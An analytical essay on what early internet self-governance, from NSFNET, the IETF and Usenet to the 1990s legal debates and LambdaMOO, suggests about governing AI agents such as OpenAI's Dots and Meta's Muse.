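# What Early Internet Self-Governance Predicts for Governing AI Agents

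## Background: the early internet and today's AI agents

The internet is a worldwide system of computer networks that exchange data using shared technical rules. In its early years, its main users were researchers, and the US government paid for much of it. As it opened to business in the first half of the 1990s, activists, lawyers and US officials argued that the state should limit its role in governing it. Some expected internet users to govern themselves, and others expected companies to govern them.

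There is now a similar argument about AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. People who hold the innovation-first view want governments to allow new technology by default and add rules only after someone has shown harm. The early internet is their obvious precedent. Whether it supports their view depends on what happened to the internet and why. The next section starts with the promises made in the 1990s, sorted into five claims.

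### The internet from 1990 to 1995

Around 1990 the internet was a network of networks. A university or laboratory ran its own network and joined the others by adopting the same pair of protocols, TCP/IP. A protocol is a shared technical rule that lets systems from different makers work together. IP gives each machine an address and moves small packets of data from network to network toward that address. TCP checks that all the packets have arrived and puts them back in order. In October 1995, a council of US agencies defined the word "internet" by these protocols, without reference to any owner or operator.

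In the United States, the long-distance lines were largely paid for by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds basic science. From 1985 it ran a national trunk network, the NSFNET backbone. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) describes a three-tier structure in which the backbone linked supercomputer centers and regional networks, and the regional networks connected the campuses. By 1989 backbone traffic was doubling every seven months. The program cost $200 million between 1986 and 1995, according to a history of the network from the Internet Society, a non-profit that some of the network's builders set up in 1991.

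NSF attached conditions to its funding. It made TCP/IP mandatory for the program when Xerox, IBM and others had rival systems. A university that took NSF money for a connection had to make that connection available to every qualified user on campus. An "acceptable use policy" barred backbone traffic that did not support research and education. At the same time, NSF encouraged the regional networks to sign up commercial customers. Those customers needed long-distance service but could not use the subsidized backbone, so private carriers such as PSI and UUNET emerged to serve them. The Internet Society calls this result predictable and intended.

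Commercial use arrived in steps, with significant changes in both 1991 and 1992. Internet veterans were still arguing over the date in a 2015 mailing-list thread, *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*. One participant had found an NSF web page that dated the change to March 1991, and a policy text from June 1992 that seemed to contradict it. The backbone shut down on April 30, 1995. Harris and Gerich report that no regional network met the original deadline of October 1994 for moving to a private carrier. After the shutdown, traffic crossed several commercial backbones that met at exchange points. The internet had about 16 million users in 1995, according to Kende's *Happy Birthday, Backbone* (2015).

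Engineers, many of them volunteers, wrote the technical rules. Since 1969 they had circulated proposals as memos called Requests for Comments, which anyone could read, criticize and build on. By the mid-1990s the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards group with self-selected members, had more than 75 working groups, which did much of their business by email. Until he died in 1998, one man, Jon Postel, edited the memos and oversaw the assignment of the numbers that the protocols needed.

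The early internet is the usual example of self-governance, meaning rules that the participants in a system make and enforce without the state. Self-governance differs from industry self-regulation, in which companies write rules for themselves and may or may not enforce them. The early internet fits the definition of self-governance only in part. Engineers wrote the standards, but a government agency paid for the backbone, chose its protocol and decided which traffic could cross it. Government money also funded the IETF's early meetings. Describing the period as order without government leaves out this role.

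### Protocols and platforms

Email works across providers because their servers follow a shared protocol, SMTP. When a person with a Gmail address writes to a friend whose employer runs its own mail server, Google's server looks up the employer's server and uses SMTP to deliver the message. The two organizations don't need a contract or a common owner. Either person can switch providers and still write to the other.

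A social network works differently. Facebook's users can reach one another because they all have accounts with the same company, which runs the service and sets its rules. A service run this way is a platform. Anyone who leaves it loses the easy way to reach everyone who stays. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Protocols, Not Platforms*, an essay on online speech, argues that Google has a strong reason to treat Gmail users well because they can easily switch to another provider, while Facebook has much less reason to treat its users well.

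The essay acknowledges that protocols also have drawbacks. Usenet, a system of discussion groups from before the web, was an open protocol, so any change needed the agreement of many parties, and hardly anyone made money by running a server. Reddit is a platform that does much the same job. Its engineers can change whatever they like, but its users have far less say in the changes. Many services combine the two approaches, with a company running a closed platform on top of an open protocol.

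### What an AI agent does

A chatbot and an agent can be built on the same language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in response to its input. An agent also has software around the model that turns some of the model's output into actions.

A traveler might ask an agent to book a flight to a conference that lands before noon and stays under a price limit. The model receives the request and a description of its available tools, such as a web browser, a calendar and a payment service. It writes a first step, perhaps a search on an airline's site. The surrounding software carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which writes the next one. This loop continues until the agent books the flight, gives up, or needs to ask the traveler a question.

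Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI offers inside ChatGPT, show the later steps in a real product. A Dot operates websites from a computer in the cloud, and it can log in with the user's saved passwords once the user approves, according to oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese news item. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that US subscribers approve purchases separately, through a service called ChatGPT Wallet. So one booking involves OpenAI, the airline, whoever stores the password, whoever moves the money, and a traveler who may have looked at the screen only to approve the login and the payment.

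Some tasks have no clear beginning. A user can give a Dot a standing assignment and then close the app. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that the price of a television its owner bought weeks earlier has dropped by $300, though the owner had not asked about it. The Dot reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner agrees.

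This means websites can no longer assume, as they long have, that the account holder is the one clicking. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) compares an agent to a broker or an estate agent, who acts for someone else and may get that person's wishes wrong. Social scientists have studied such arrangements for decades as "principal-agent" problems, where the principal is the person the agent acts for. A password establishes whose account is in use, but not which agent is acting, what exactly the owner authorized, for how long, or how the owner can withdraw permission.

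### From one agent to an ecosystem

The same trip becomes more complicated if the sellers have agents as well. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a conference trip in which the traveler's software would have to deal with separate agents for the airline, the hotel and the ground transport. They would meet on the open internet, where some agents cooperate and some compete. An agent ecosystem is many agents from different makers, together with the protocols, websites, payment systems and people they deal with. The makers are already writing protocols for these dealings, including ones that connect agents to tools and to each other.

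AI agents can cause problems collectively even when each one does exactly what its owner wants. Suppose a thousand diners' agents each hold four restaurant tables for Saturday while the diners decide where to eat. Each diner gains a little convenience, but the restaurants lose money on empty tables and other people can't book them. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. The diners have little reason to stop, and neither does the company that provides the agents, because its customers are happy. This is why externalities are the textbook argument for rules imposed from outside.

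### How many people use agents

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched a personal agent called Muse in late summer 2026. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by October 21 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Reaching that number took about a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number of accounts overstates use, however. Internal Meta data from a few weeks after the launch, reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, show a little over 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week. On December 2, OpenAI added Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription worldwide. Before that, a personal account needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100.

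AI agents are still rarely seen on the web as a whole. In *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, Packer (2026) classed 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days in November as agents browsing for a person. Another 44% were other kinds of bots. Packer sells a detection service with a few dozen customers, most of whom presumably signed up because they had a bot problem, so the sample is small and skewed. However, he has a commercial incentive to find more agents, which makes the low figure more credible.

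Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) does not necessarily contradict him. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites, finds that more than half of the traffic reaching its customers is automated. That total covers every kind of bot, and agents are only its fastest-growing part.

Agents deserve attention mainly because their traffic is growing quickly. Packer cites a study by Microsoft Clarity, a web analytics service, in which agent traffic rose 88% in three weeks. A quarter of the agent sessions reached a checkout page and a fifth submitted a form. He also warns against extrapolating from this growth, which he compares to predicting a toddler's height from a newborn's first months. In late 2026, agents have millions of users and a tiny but fast-growing share of traffic. The internet was in much the same state when people made their promises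 about it, which makes the comparison tempting.

### How the past can count as evidence

The argument that AI agents will do well under light rules because the internet did is sound only if the mechanism behind the internet's outcome is also present for agents. Checking this requires stating the promise of self-governance as a claim that could turn out false, finding out what happened, working out what caused it, and looking for that cause in the case of agents.

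NSFNET is a good test of the claim that the commercial internet grew because the government got out of the way. The outcome fits the claim, since by 1995 there were plenty of private long-distance carriers and commercial use took off. But the government's withdrawal was only part of the cause. It followed ten years of public funding, a compulsory protocol and a ban on commercial traffic that pushed paying customers toward the new carriers.

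That mechanism is mostly missing for AI agents. Private companies pay for Muse and Dots, and no funder can require an open protocol as a condition of a grant, as NSF could. The success of 1995 is therefore weak evidence that agent makers, left alone, will agree on shared open rules, though they may do so for their own reasons.

The same procedure can also support the optimists. Gmail users can take their contacts and leave, which puts some pressure on Google to treat them well. If people could move an agent's memory, saved tasks and permissions to a rival just as easily, agent makers would face the same pressure. Whether people can do this can be checked by examining the products.

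Even careful reasoning of this kind has limits, because there is only one internet and nobody can rerun the 1990s with a stricter Congress to see what would change. Researchers can learn something by comparing cases within it, such as email with social networks or the United States with Europe, but these cases influenced one another, so they are not independent trials.

Hindsight also distorts the record. Because TCP/IP won, openness now looks like the general reason protocols succeed. But in the early 1980s TCP/IP was one of several competing protocols, and many vendors saw it as a nuisance to add to their own systems. Usenet was open too, and platforms displaced it, so it is a counterexample to a rule such as "open protocols prevail."

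The people who use the analogy also have a stake in it. *Protocols, Not Platforms* describes the early internet in order to recommend a return to it. The Internet Society's founders built the network whose history it tells. Companies that sell agents favor the early internet as a precedent for light rules, while their critics prefer to talk about social media. These interests don't make any particular claim false, but they are a good reason to check what each account leaves out.

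Much of what kept order on the early internet depended on people caring about their reputations, feeling embarrassed, and leaving bad forums when they got tired of them. An agent that its owner can copy or replace in a minute has no reputation of its own to lose. Its maker and owner do, provided that someone can trace the agent's actions back to them.

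## 1990 to 1998: the claim that cyberspace would govern itself

Reputation and embarrassment can keep order among people who expect to meet again. By the mid-1990s, many strangers were arriving online, some of them to make money. Johnson (1994), in *Lawmaking and Law Enforcement in Cyberspace*, expected that social pressure would soon not be enough. He asked who should write and enforce the rules of "cyberspace," the word people then used for the online world.

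Johnson, an American lawyer, wanted cyberspace to be governed by system operators, the people who ran online services and handed out the passwords. Each operator already set the terms for using a service and could banish anyone who broke them. Johnson admitted that users couldn't really negotiate those terms, but he thought that the variety of services gave them a meaningful choice and that anyone who disliked every service could start a new one cheaply.

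He also saw that this arrangement stopped working when a user of one service sent abuse to a user of another, because the victim's operator couldn't take away the sender's password. So he proposed that operators publish draft rules, collect comments, commit to the rules they could accept, and refuse to connect to services that broke their commitments. He wasn't very worried that operators would collude against users, since operators want more traffic, though he added that the only way to be sure was to try it.

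### Barlow's Declaration

In February 1996 Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, which included the Communications Decency Act's restrictions on obscene and indecent material online. (The same law contained Section 230, under which online services are generally not liable for what others post.) In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, the writer and activist Barlow (1996) answered the world's governments on behalf of internet users, though he conceded that nobody had elected him to do so.

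Barlow told governments that they had no right to rule online and no means of doing so. He argued that just governments need the consent of the governed, and that existing governments had never asked internet users for it. They also couldn't keep order online by physical force, because people's online identities have no bodies. He expected order to come instead from ethics, self-interest and concern for the common good. He thought the Golden Rule was the only law that all the internet's cultures would accept.

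Barlow's point about bodies is weak because an online identity's owner has a body, and the owner and the computers involved are always in some country. He was also wrong about where the internet came from. He called cyberspace "an act of nature" that had grown through its users' collective actions, but the US government had paid for the internet's backbone and had shut it down less than a year earlier. He gave no procedure for dealing with someone who ignores the Golden Rule, whereas Johnson had at least tried to provide one.

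In 1997 the US Supreme Court struck down part of the Communications Decency Act for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. So a national court applying national law gave internet users much of what Barlow wanted.

### Law and borders, step by step

Johnson and Post reached a similar conclusion in *Law and Borders* (1996), but through a legal argument. They gave four reasons why laws normally stop at borders. A government can punish people inside its territory, and what those people do mostly affects others nearby. The people who live there have a say in making the laws, and travelers can tell from the border that the rules are about to change. The second reason explains why a Jones' Restaurant in Rio de Janeiro and another in Oslo can share a name without legal trouble, since they have no customers in common.

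They then argued that the internet undermines all four reasons:

- **Power.** Too many messages cross borders for officials to inspect. US customs had already given up asking people to declare material sent by modem, and a determined user could make a connection appear to come from somewhere else.
- **Effects.** A website hosted in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one hosted in Belgium or Belize.
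- **Legitimacy.** The people a website affects may live anywhere, so no single country's citizens have the best claim to regulate it.
- **Notice.** Users rarely know where a server is, and an address ending in ".uk" may belong to a machine outside the United Kingdom.

Minnesota's attorney general claimed the right to regulate gambling on a foreign web page because a Minnesotan could open it. Johnson and Post argued that if this reasoning were valid, Singapore and Iraq could also regulate American websites, and every site would have to obey every country's laws at once.

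Their solution was to treat cyberspace as a separate place, with a border at the screen and the password that nobody crosses by accident. A customer of America Online (AOL), a large online service at the time, could read AOL's terms instead of guessing whether the laws of Germany or Tennessee applied. A company could protect a name on the internet through one registry for the whole network instead of registering it in each country.

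In Johnson and Post's account, operators and users would write the rules for cyberspace. Operators could banish people, and users had their own customs, including shunning those who misbehaved. Johnson and Post compared this to the medieval "law merchant", which traders developed for themselves because the local lord's courts mainly knew about land.

Johnson and Post also thought this law would have a better claim to people's consent than national law does. A French citizen who prefers Armenian law has to move to Armenia, which hardly anyone will do, so staying in France is weak evidence of consent to French law. An internet user can switch between sets of rules many times a day, so staying under one is stronger evidence of consent, and rules that people dislike will lose users.

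Lastly, Johnson and Post asked governments to defer to these rules. Governments already let churches, clubs and stock exchanges make many of their own rules, and under a doctrine called comity, courts often respect the laws of other countries. They wanted the same respect for online rules, as long as those rules did not seriously harm the vital interests of people who never went online.

A lot depends on that last condition, because someone has to decide which interests are vital. Johnson and Post gave the example of a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money, run from a Cayman Islands web page that Minnesotans can open. They concluded that Minnesota could not ban it, and trusted the people who run online systems to keep their own territory safe. But here the swindler runs the web page himself, so banishment would work only if whoever connected him to the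 network chose to cut him off, and his victims in Minnesota could not force that.

### The Clinton administration's Framework

The White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published in July 1997, came from people who had no quarrel with government as such. They wanted more business online and thought that fear of regulation was holding it back. They set out five principles:

1. The private sector should lead, and governments should encourage industry self-regulation where possible.
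2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on online business, such as unnecessary regulations and new taxes and tariffs.
3. Where governments do have to act, they should aim for a legal environment that is "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple."
4. Governments should recognize that the internet is decentralized and has a tradition of governing itself from the bottom up, so rules made for telephones, radio and television may not fit it.
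5. The legal framework should be consistent worldwide, wherever the buyer and seller live.

The White House's "minimalist" approach still left government many jobs. It wanted governments to protect competition, intellectual property and privacy, prevent fraud, and help people settle disputes. It backed new copyright treaties, and a uniform commercial code so that courts everywhere would enforce online contracts. It also promoted encryption that lets someone recover a lost key, and supported legislation on when police could obtain those keys. The administration thought online commerce would fail without the legal concepts of property that Barlow had said did not apply online.

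The administration relied on companies most to protect privacy. In the Framework, it preferred industry's own efforts to regulation, but said it would reconsider if those efforts failed to protect people. It warned more bluntly that government action might be necessary for data collected from children.

The White House argued that unnecessary rules would hold back growth by raising prices and reducing what companies offer, and that technology changes so fast that a rule is likely to be out of date by the time it takes effect. It forecast that online commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century if governments held back. It cited the internet's growth up to then, which it credited mainly to private companies while acknowledging that government had helped to finance the early network.

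The Clinton administration's 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce warned that governments would risk inhibiting innovation if they tried to set technical standards for the internet. But the National Science Foundation had done almost exactly that with TCP/IP, which was one reason there was a single internet for companies to expand. The administration may still have been right about 1997, since a rule that helps start a network can hold it back later, but the example of technical standards doesn't show that. This weakness in the evidence matters today because people who want light rules for AI still praise the Framework.

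### Five claims

Barlow, Johnson and Post, and the White House promised different things. Their promises contain five narrower claims that can be checked against what happened, which is more useful than asking whether "self-governance" as a whole came true.

| Claim | What it means | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement claim | States cannot effectively apply their laws online | Barlow; Johnson and Post |
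| Exit claim | Users who can leave will keep online rule-makers honest | Johnson; Johnson and Post |
| Self-regulation claim | Companies' own rules will protect users well enough | White House, with a threat to step in; Johnson and Post, for operators |
| Dispersion claim | Cheap entry will keep power online spread out | All of them, mostly as an assumption |
| Growth claim | Light regulation brings growth, and early rules do more harm than good | White House |

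The dispersion claim got the least argument. Barlow promised a world that anyone could enter, whatever their economic power. Johnson and Post wrote that people could create a new online service "instantly," and so saw little need for a legal right of access to any particular service. The White House noted that the internet let people start businesses with less money. All three described how easy it was to enter, but spent much less time on whether early entrants would grow too big to challenge.

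The exit claim depends on the dispersion claim, because leaving a service only puts pressure on its owner if users have somewhere else to go. The White House's version of the self-regulation claim depends on the enforcement claim being false, because a threat to regulate has no force if governments can't regulate. The administration did say that tariffs would be hard to collect on products delivered electronically, but nearly everything else in the Framework assumes that national laws work online.

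The growth claim could be true even if the enforcement claim is false, because a government might be able to regulate the internet and still be wise to hold back.

### Objections from ordinary law

At a 1996 University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace, Judge Frank Easterbrook argued that there was no more a law of cyberspace than a law of the horse. Courts apply the general law of contracts and injuries when people buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, and Easterbrook thought lawyers should handle the internet the same way.

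The joke is a good reason to doubt that the internet needs its own branch of law, but it doesn't show that governments can enforce ordinary law online. Goldsmith (1998) addressed that question in *Against Cyberanarchy*, which directly challenged Johnson and Post's argument.

He answered the problem of every law applying at once by distinguishing between passing a law and enforcing it. A country can claim to bind the whole world, but in general it can only punish people who are on its territory or own something there, or whom another country will help it reach. Most American website owners therefore had little to fear from Singapore.

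Goldsmith replied that when a website moves abroad to escape a country's laws, the country can still act on whatever remains within its borders. It can penalize local users, require local internet providers to block material, or regulate the banks and card companies that handle the payments. Some people will get around these measures, just as some fifteen-year-olds get into bars with fake IDs, but an imperfect law can still be effective if it makes the activity difficult or expensive enough to deter many people.

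Both sides cited the case of CompuServe, another large online service. In December 1995 the Justice Ministry of Bavaria threatened to prosecute it for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe couldn't block them for Germany alone, so it blocked them for customers everywhere. Johnson and Post's side saw this as one country's law affecting users worldwide.

Goldsmith thought what CompuServe did next mattered more. It gave its German customers software to block the material themselves and began looking for a way to filter it only in Germany. In 1998 Goldsmith called the technology for this new and crude, but he expected it to improve quickly. He thought websites would end up like newspaper publishers, who already choose where to distribute their papers and are liable for the harm they cause there.

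Goldsmith's other main objection was about consent. He separated default laws, which people can replace by agreement, from mandatory laws, which apply regardless of what they agree. Online communities could reasonably write their own versions of the default laws. But mandatory laws often exist to protect people outside the agreement, who have not consented to it. If someone illegally uploads a book, for example, its author may never have been online. These harms are externalities, and they can occur even when every member of an online community accepts its rules.

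I think this is the most damaging objection to Johnson and Post, because it doesn't depend on how the technology develops. But Goldsmith said only that governments could legitimately regulate the internet, and took no position on whether they should. His article doesn't challenge the growth claim.

Post (2002), in *Against “Against Cyberanarchy”*, answered Goldsmith with a scene on a New York street corner around 1900. One law professor says that the telegraph changes everything. Another replies that a telegram is just a faster letter, and that settled law forbids California from regulating what happens in New York. Courts later proved the second professor wrong by letting states regulate outside conduct that had substantial effects at home. Goldsmith relied on that newer rule, and Post asked why it should not change too. Post also argued that the internet was more than another way to send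 mail, because one person could now make an offer to millions of people instantly, at almost no cost, and they could all accept it just as quickly.

Post was right that law changes when the world does, but in his own example the change gave governments more reach, which weakens it as a precedent for giving them less. Goldsmith had also addressed scale, pointing out that online gambling was easier than phoning a bookmaker, so more people gambled and governments became keener to regulate it.

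In *The Failure of the Rule of Law in Cyberspace*, Holland (2005) judged that the way Johnson and Post framed the question forced them into positions they couldn't defend. He still concluded that governing the internet through separate national laws falls short of the rule of law.

### Code as regulation

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, made a different argument against self-governance. In *What Larry Doesn't Get*, a review of Lessig's 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, Post (2000) accepts most of Lessig's description of the internet but rejects his conclusions.

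Lessig argued that four things regulate what people do: law, markets, social norms and architecture, his term for how things are built. Laws and prices affect smokers, and so does the smell of cigarettes, because a strong smell limits where people can smoke. Online, the architecture is code, which programmers can change.

AOL was his main example. Its software let each customer use up to five names, which made anonymity easy. It also limited members to speaking to 23 others at once, while AOL's owners could write to everybody. This limit made a rule against mass protest unnecessary, because members had no chat room large enough to hold one.

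If Lessig is right, Barlow was mistaken to think that the internet was free by nature. It was hard to regulate in 1995 because its code didn't reveal who or where people were. Lessig expected companies to change that code for commercial reasons, and governments to push for changes that made people easier to regulate. Left alone, he wrote, cyberspace would become "a perfect tool of control." He therefore wanted people to decide about code collectively, through politics.

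Post agreed that code regulates people and that this matters enormously, but he didn't think people should choose the code through politics. He wanted many people to build different systems and let users choose among them, which repeats the exit claim.

Lessig and Post disagreed most sharply over the "blackhole list" kept by the Mail Abuse Prevention System, a private group. It listed internet providers that the group believed were helping people send junk email. Other providers could subscribe and delete all mail to or from the addresses on the list. Lessig called the people who ran such schemes vigilantes and said that important policy about the network should not come from them. Post thought they could just as well be called activists, and that their decentralized methods were a perfectly reasonable way to make policy.

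The scheme resembles the boycott Johnson proposed in 1994, but Johnson wanted operators to debate each rule in public first and suggested that users might appeal before an operator banished them. Without steps like these, Lessig's complaint seems fair. Someone whose mail disappears because a provider is on a list has not chosen the rule and may not know about it.

### The cost of leaving

Netanel (2000), in *Cyberspace Self-Governance*, gave the fullest reply to the exit claim. He thought the argument that states couldn't regulate the internet had already been refuted, and asked whether self-governance would be more democratic than government, as its supporters claimed.

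Netanel, a law professor, doubted that users choose between sets of rules. He admitted that he had never picked one website over another for its terms of use and rarely read them. He also questioned the usual reply, that a few careful customers are enough to keep companies honest for everyone else, because companies online can treat customers differently. They can stop tracking the few people who object and go on tracking the rest.

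Leaving can also be hard, because people get attached to their online communities and spend time learning how a service works. Leaving a whole network such as AOL was hard for the same reasons that leaving Facebook is now. Netanel expected leaving to get harder, because people prefer the network that most others already use and because large media companies could afford to capture most of the audience. That is also an objection to the dispersion claim, though in 2000 it was still a prediction.

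He also noticed that supporters of online self-governance were counting on both close communities and easy exit, which work against each other. A community's customs survive when members stay long enough to learn and care about them. If leaving is easy, members have little reason to do the tiring work of keeping a discussion civil, and one or two angry people can wreck it. But members who care enough to do that work are hurt by leaving, so a minority that loses an argument can't simply walk away.

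Netanel worried especially about people whom a majority or an owner might shut out. The text-based internet hid people's race and sex, but he feared that video and online profiles would let communities discriminate. Much of the world had no telephone line, let alone internet access. To protect minorities, internet users would need a body to make and enforce common rules. That body would be a kind of state, no closer to its citizens than the governments Barlow had rejected. Netanel thought democratic states were more likely than any such body to protect people's rights, but he did not want them to step in every time, since private groups need some freedom to run themselves.

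The critics disagreed with one another almost as much as they disagreed with Post. Easterbrook and Goldsmith thought general law could handle the internet's problems, which they saw as familiar, while Lessig thought the internet demanded a new understanding of regulation. Easterbrook also had much in common with the people he teased. He thought lawmakers understood the technology poorly, and he wanted them to set clear property rights and then let people bargain.

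Goldsmith and Lessig disagreed most about filters and identity checks, though both expected them to spread. Goldsmith welcomed them because they would let each country apply its own laws without disturbing the others, while Lessig thought they would take away the internet's freedom. If they were right that these tools would spread, the enforcement claim was doubtful, whether or not the change was a good one.

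## 1988 to 2015: where self-governance worked and where it failed

While the lawyers argued about whether the internet could govern itself, engineers, hobbyists and companies were already trying to do it. Their attempts test the White House's self-regulation claim, that companies' own rules would protect users well enough. This is an easier test than one limited to companies would be, because many of the rule-makers were volunteers with nothing to sell.

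### Standards without penalties

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer group that writes the internet's technical rules, is the best example of successful self-governance. Anyone who joined a working group's mailing list could help write a standard. The IETF had no official members and so couldn't count votes. A chair decided when the group had reached "rough consensus," meaning that most people agreed and the group had addressed the remaining objections. At meetings, chairs sometimes gauged support by asking people to hum for or against a proposal.

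To get past the first official stage, a proposal's supporters also had to show at least two independently written programs that implemented it and worked together. This kept out many ideas that seemed sound but didn't work in practice.

In 1992 the Internet Architecture Board, a small senior committee, proposed building the next version of IP on a rival family of protocols. Engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) objected so strongly that the board backed down. At the IETF's meeting that summer, David Clark, an MIT engineer who had helped design the internet, said the engineers rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code." The IETF then gave the job of choosing its leaders to a committee chosen by lot from volunteers who attend its meetings.

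The IETF can't fine or expel a company that ignores a standard, but companies usually comply because their products otherwise won't work with everyone else's.

The IETF has had much less success replacing standards that people already use. In December 1995 it published IPv6, a new version of IP, because the old version allowed only about 4.3 billion addresses. Twenty years later, only about a tenth of Google's users were connecting over IPv6.

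### Usenet's names and Usenet's spam

The people who ran Usenet, a system of discussion groups, tried to govern themselves on two problems and solved one. The first was what to call the groups and who could start one. According to *Democratic Structures in Cyberspace*, a 1998 MIT student paper by Chung, Linder and colleagues, a circle of server administrators whom users nicknamed the Backbone Cabal took charge of renaming the groups in 1986. Users protested that a few young male computer experts shouldn't decide for everybody, and they forced changes before the administrators finished in 1987.

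Later, Usenet users voted on new groups. Someone who wanted to add a group to one of the main categories posted a proposal, which users discussed for 30 days. If they agreed on a name and a charter, neutral volunteers ran a vote. The group needed two-thirds of the votes and at least 100 more votes for than against. People who found this tedious could create a group in the "alt" category by sending a single message. The only sanction was that each server's administrator decided which groups to carry, so a silly group reached hardly anyone. Chung and colleagues judged the voting system the most effective of Usenet's arrangements.

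The second problem was advertising. In April 1994 two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted a separate copy of an advertisement for their immigration services to each of more than 5,000 Usenet groups, so a person who read twenty groups saw it twenty times. Angry users sent so much mail that the computers of the lawyers' internet provider crashed, and the provider closed their account. The lawyers said the advertisement had brought in about $100,000 of business, and they wrote a book telling others how to do the same.

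Volunteers then began removing spam by forging "cancel" messages, which people used to withdraw their own articles. This worked because Usenet's servers had no way to check who had sent a cancel message. The volunteers judged an article by how widely its author had spread it, not by what it said, because they didn't want to become censors. They settled on the Breidbart Index, which is the sum of the square roots of the number of groups each copy reached. One message posted jointly to nine groups scores 3, while nine separate copies, one per group, score 9 in total. A score of 20 within 45 days justified cancellation. Administrators who disagreed could set their servers to ignore these cancellations.

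The volunteers could also penalize a whole provider by canceling everything its customers posted, which was known as the "Usenet Death Penalty." In August 1997 they imposed it on UUNET, one of the largest commercial carriers, and lifted it within days, once UUNET acted against its spammers. The blackhole list that Lessig and Post argued about was a similar penalty for email.

These penalties worked for a while on providers that cared about their customers, but the volunteers never caught up with the spammers. Some users gave up on open groups. Regulars of one group that debunked urban legends moved much of their conversation to invitation-only mailing lists. In 1997 others started Usenet II, which accepted articles only from approved sites. Its founders put "czars" in charge of each category, and member sites could vote to expel an offender. These users got less spam by giving up the openness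 that had made Usenet attractive. Congress did not pass a law against deceptive bulk email until 2003.

### Why one problem was easier

Usenet's users, servers and customs were the same for both problems, so the difference must lie in the problems themselves. Suppose two networks must each decide whether to adopt a new protocol and whether to stop their own customers from sending junk. Stopping junk lowers a network's own payoff by 3 and raises the other network's by 5. In each cell of this table, the first number is the first network's payoff and the second is the second network's.

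| Who does it | Adopting a new protocol | Stopping junk |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Only the first | 0, 0 | −3, 5 |
| Only the second | 0, 0 | 5, −3 |
| Neither | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

Economists call the protocol decision a coordination problem. Once both networks have adopted the protocol, a network that drops it cuts its own payoff from 4 to 0, which is why IETF standards hold without penalties. But if neither network has adopted it, each gets 3, and a network that moves first gets 0. Something like this happened with IPv6. A real network can run both versions at once, so it can move first without losing its connections, but doing so costs money and brings little reward. TCP/IP overcame this problem partly because the National Science Foundation required its use.

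Junk is an externality because the harm falls on the other network. Whatever the other network does, a network is better off by 3 if it lets its customers send junk. Both networks therefore allow it and get 0, although each would get 2 if both stopped it. Good manners can get people who know one another to cooperate, but Canter and Siegel didn't care what Usenet users thought of them.

Now suppose a network can cut off a neighbor that sends junk, and that this lowers the offender's payoff by 4. If the other network stops its junk, a network that does nothing gets 1 instead of 5, which is less than the 2 it gets by stopping its own junk. If the other network does nothing, a network gets −4 by doing nothing and −3 by stopping its junk, so stopping is still better. Any penalty above 3, the amount a network loses by stopping its junk, has the same effect. So voluntary rules can control an externality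 if someone can exclude or punish the people who cause it.

Some supporters of private rules acknowledged this. A 1998 Cato Institute paper praised the medieval law merchant, which Johnson and Post also used as a precedent, and explained that it worked through the threat of ostracism. Lemley (1999), in *The Law and Economics of Internet Norms*, was more skeptical that courts should defer to online customs. He pointed out that most plans for private rule on the internet still need some authority to define property and enforce contracts. He also cited the law professor Richard Epstein's point that customs may need legal force when people systematically break them. Lemley admitted that his essay was one-sided, since he hadn't tried to weigh these problems against the failings of public law.

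### LambdaMOO hands over power and takes it back

Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox, opened LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, in 1990. Players chatted, moved between rooms and programmed new objects. A few administrators, called "wizards," decided who could enter and what players could do. As LambdaMOO grew, the wizards couldn't keep up with the work, and players disliked answering to a small group with absolute power, according to *The History of LambdaMoo*, an account on Stanford's computer science site.

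In December 1992 Curtis announced that the wizards would stop judging players' behavior and do only technical work. When some players pointed out that he could still switch the whole thing off, he told them they had nothing to fear "for the foreseeable future."

In March 1993 a player using the name Mr. Bungle wrote a program that made other players' characters appear to perform obscene acts against their owners' will. Dibbell (1993) gave the best-known account in *A Rape in Cyberspace*, noting that the people involved were mostly university students typing from places as far apart as New York and Sydney, and that no court would have called it rape. Many players were still outraged. About thirty characters, including Mr. Bungle, met to discuss what to do but reached no decision. Afterward one wizard (administrator) deleted Mr. Bungle on his own initiative.

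Curtis then set up a system of petitions and ballots so that players could make such decisions themselves. A player needed ten signatures to send a petition to the wizards, who checked it before it could go to a vote. If it won by two to one, the wizards had to carry it out.

The system lasted about three years. In 1994 the wizards bypassed the dispute procedure to bar another player, SamIAm, because they thought the charges were too delicate for it. In 1995 a bill of rights and a constitution both failed at the ballot, partly because few players cared about politics and nobody was sure what the texts would forbid. On May 16, 1996, the wizards took back control. Curtis wrote that disruptive players had made the wizards' working environment "intolerably hostile" and that nobody had found a way to stop them.

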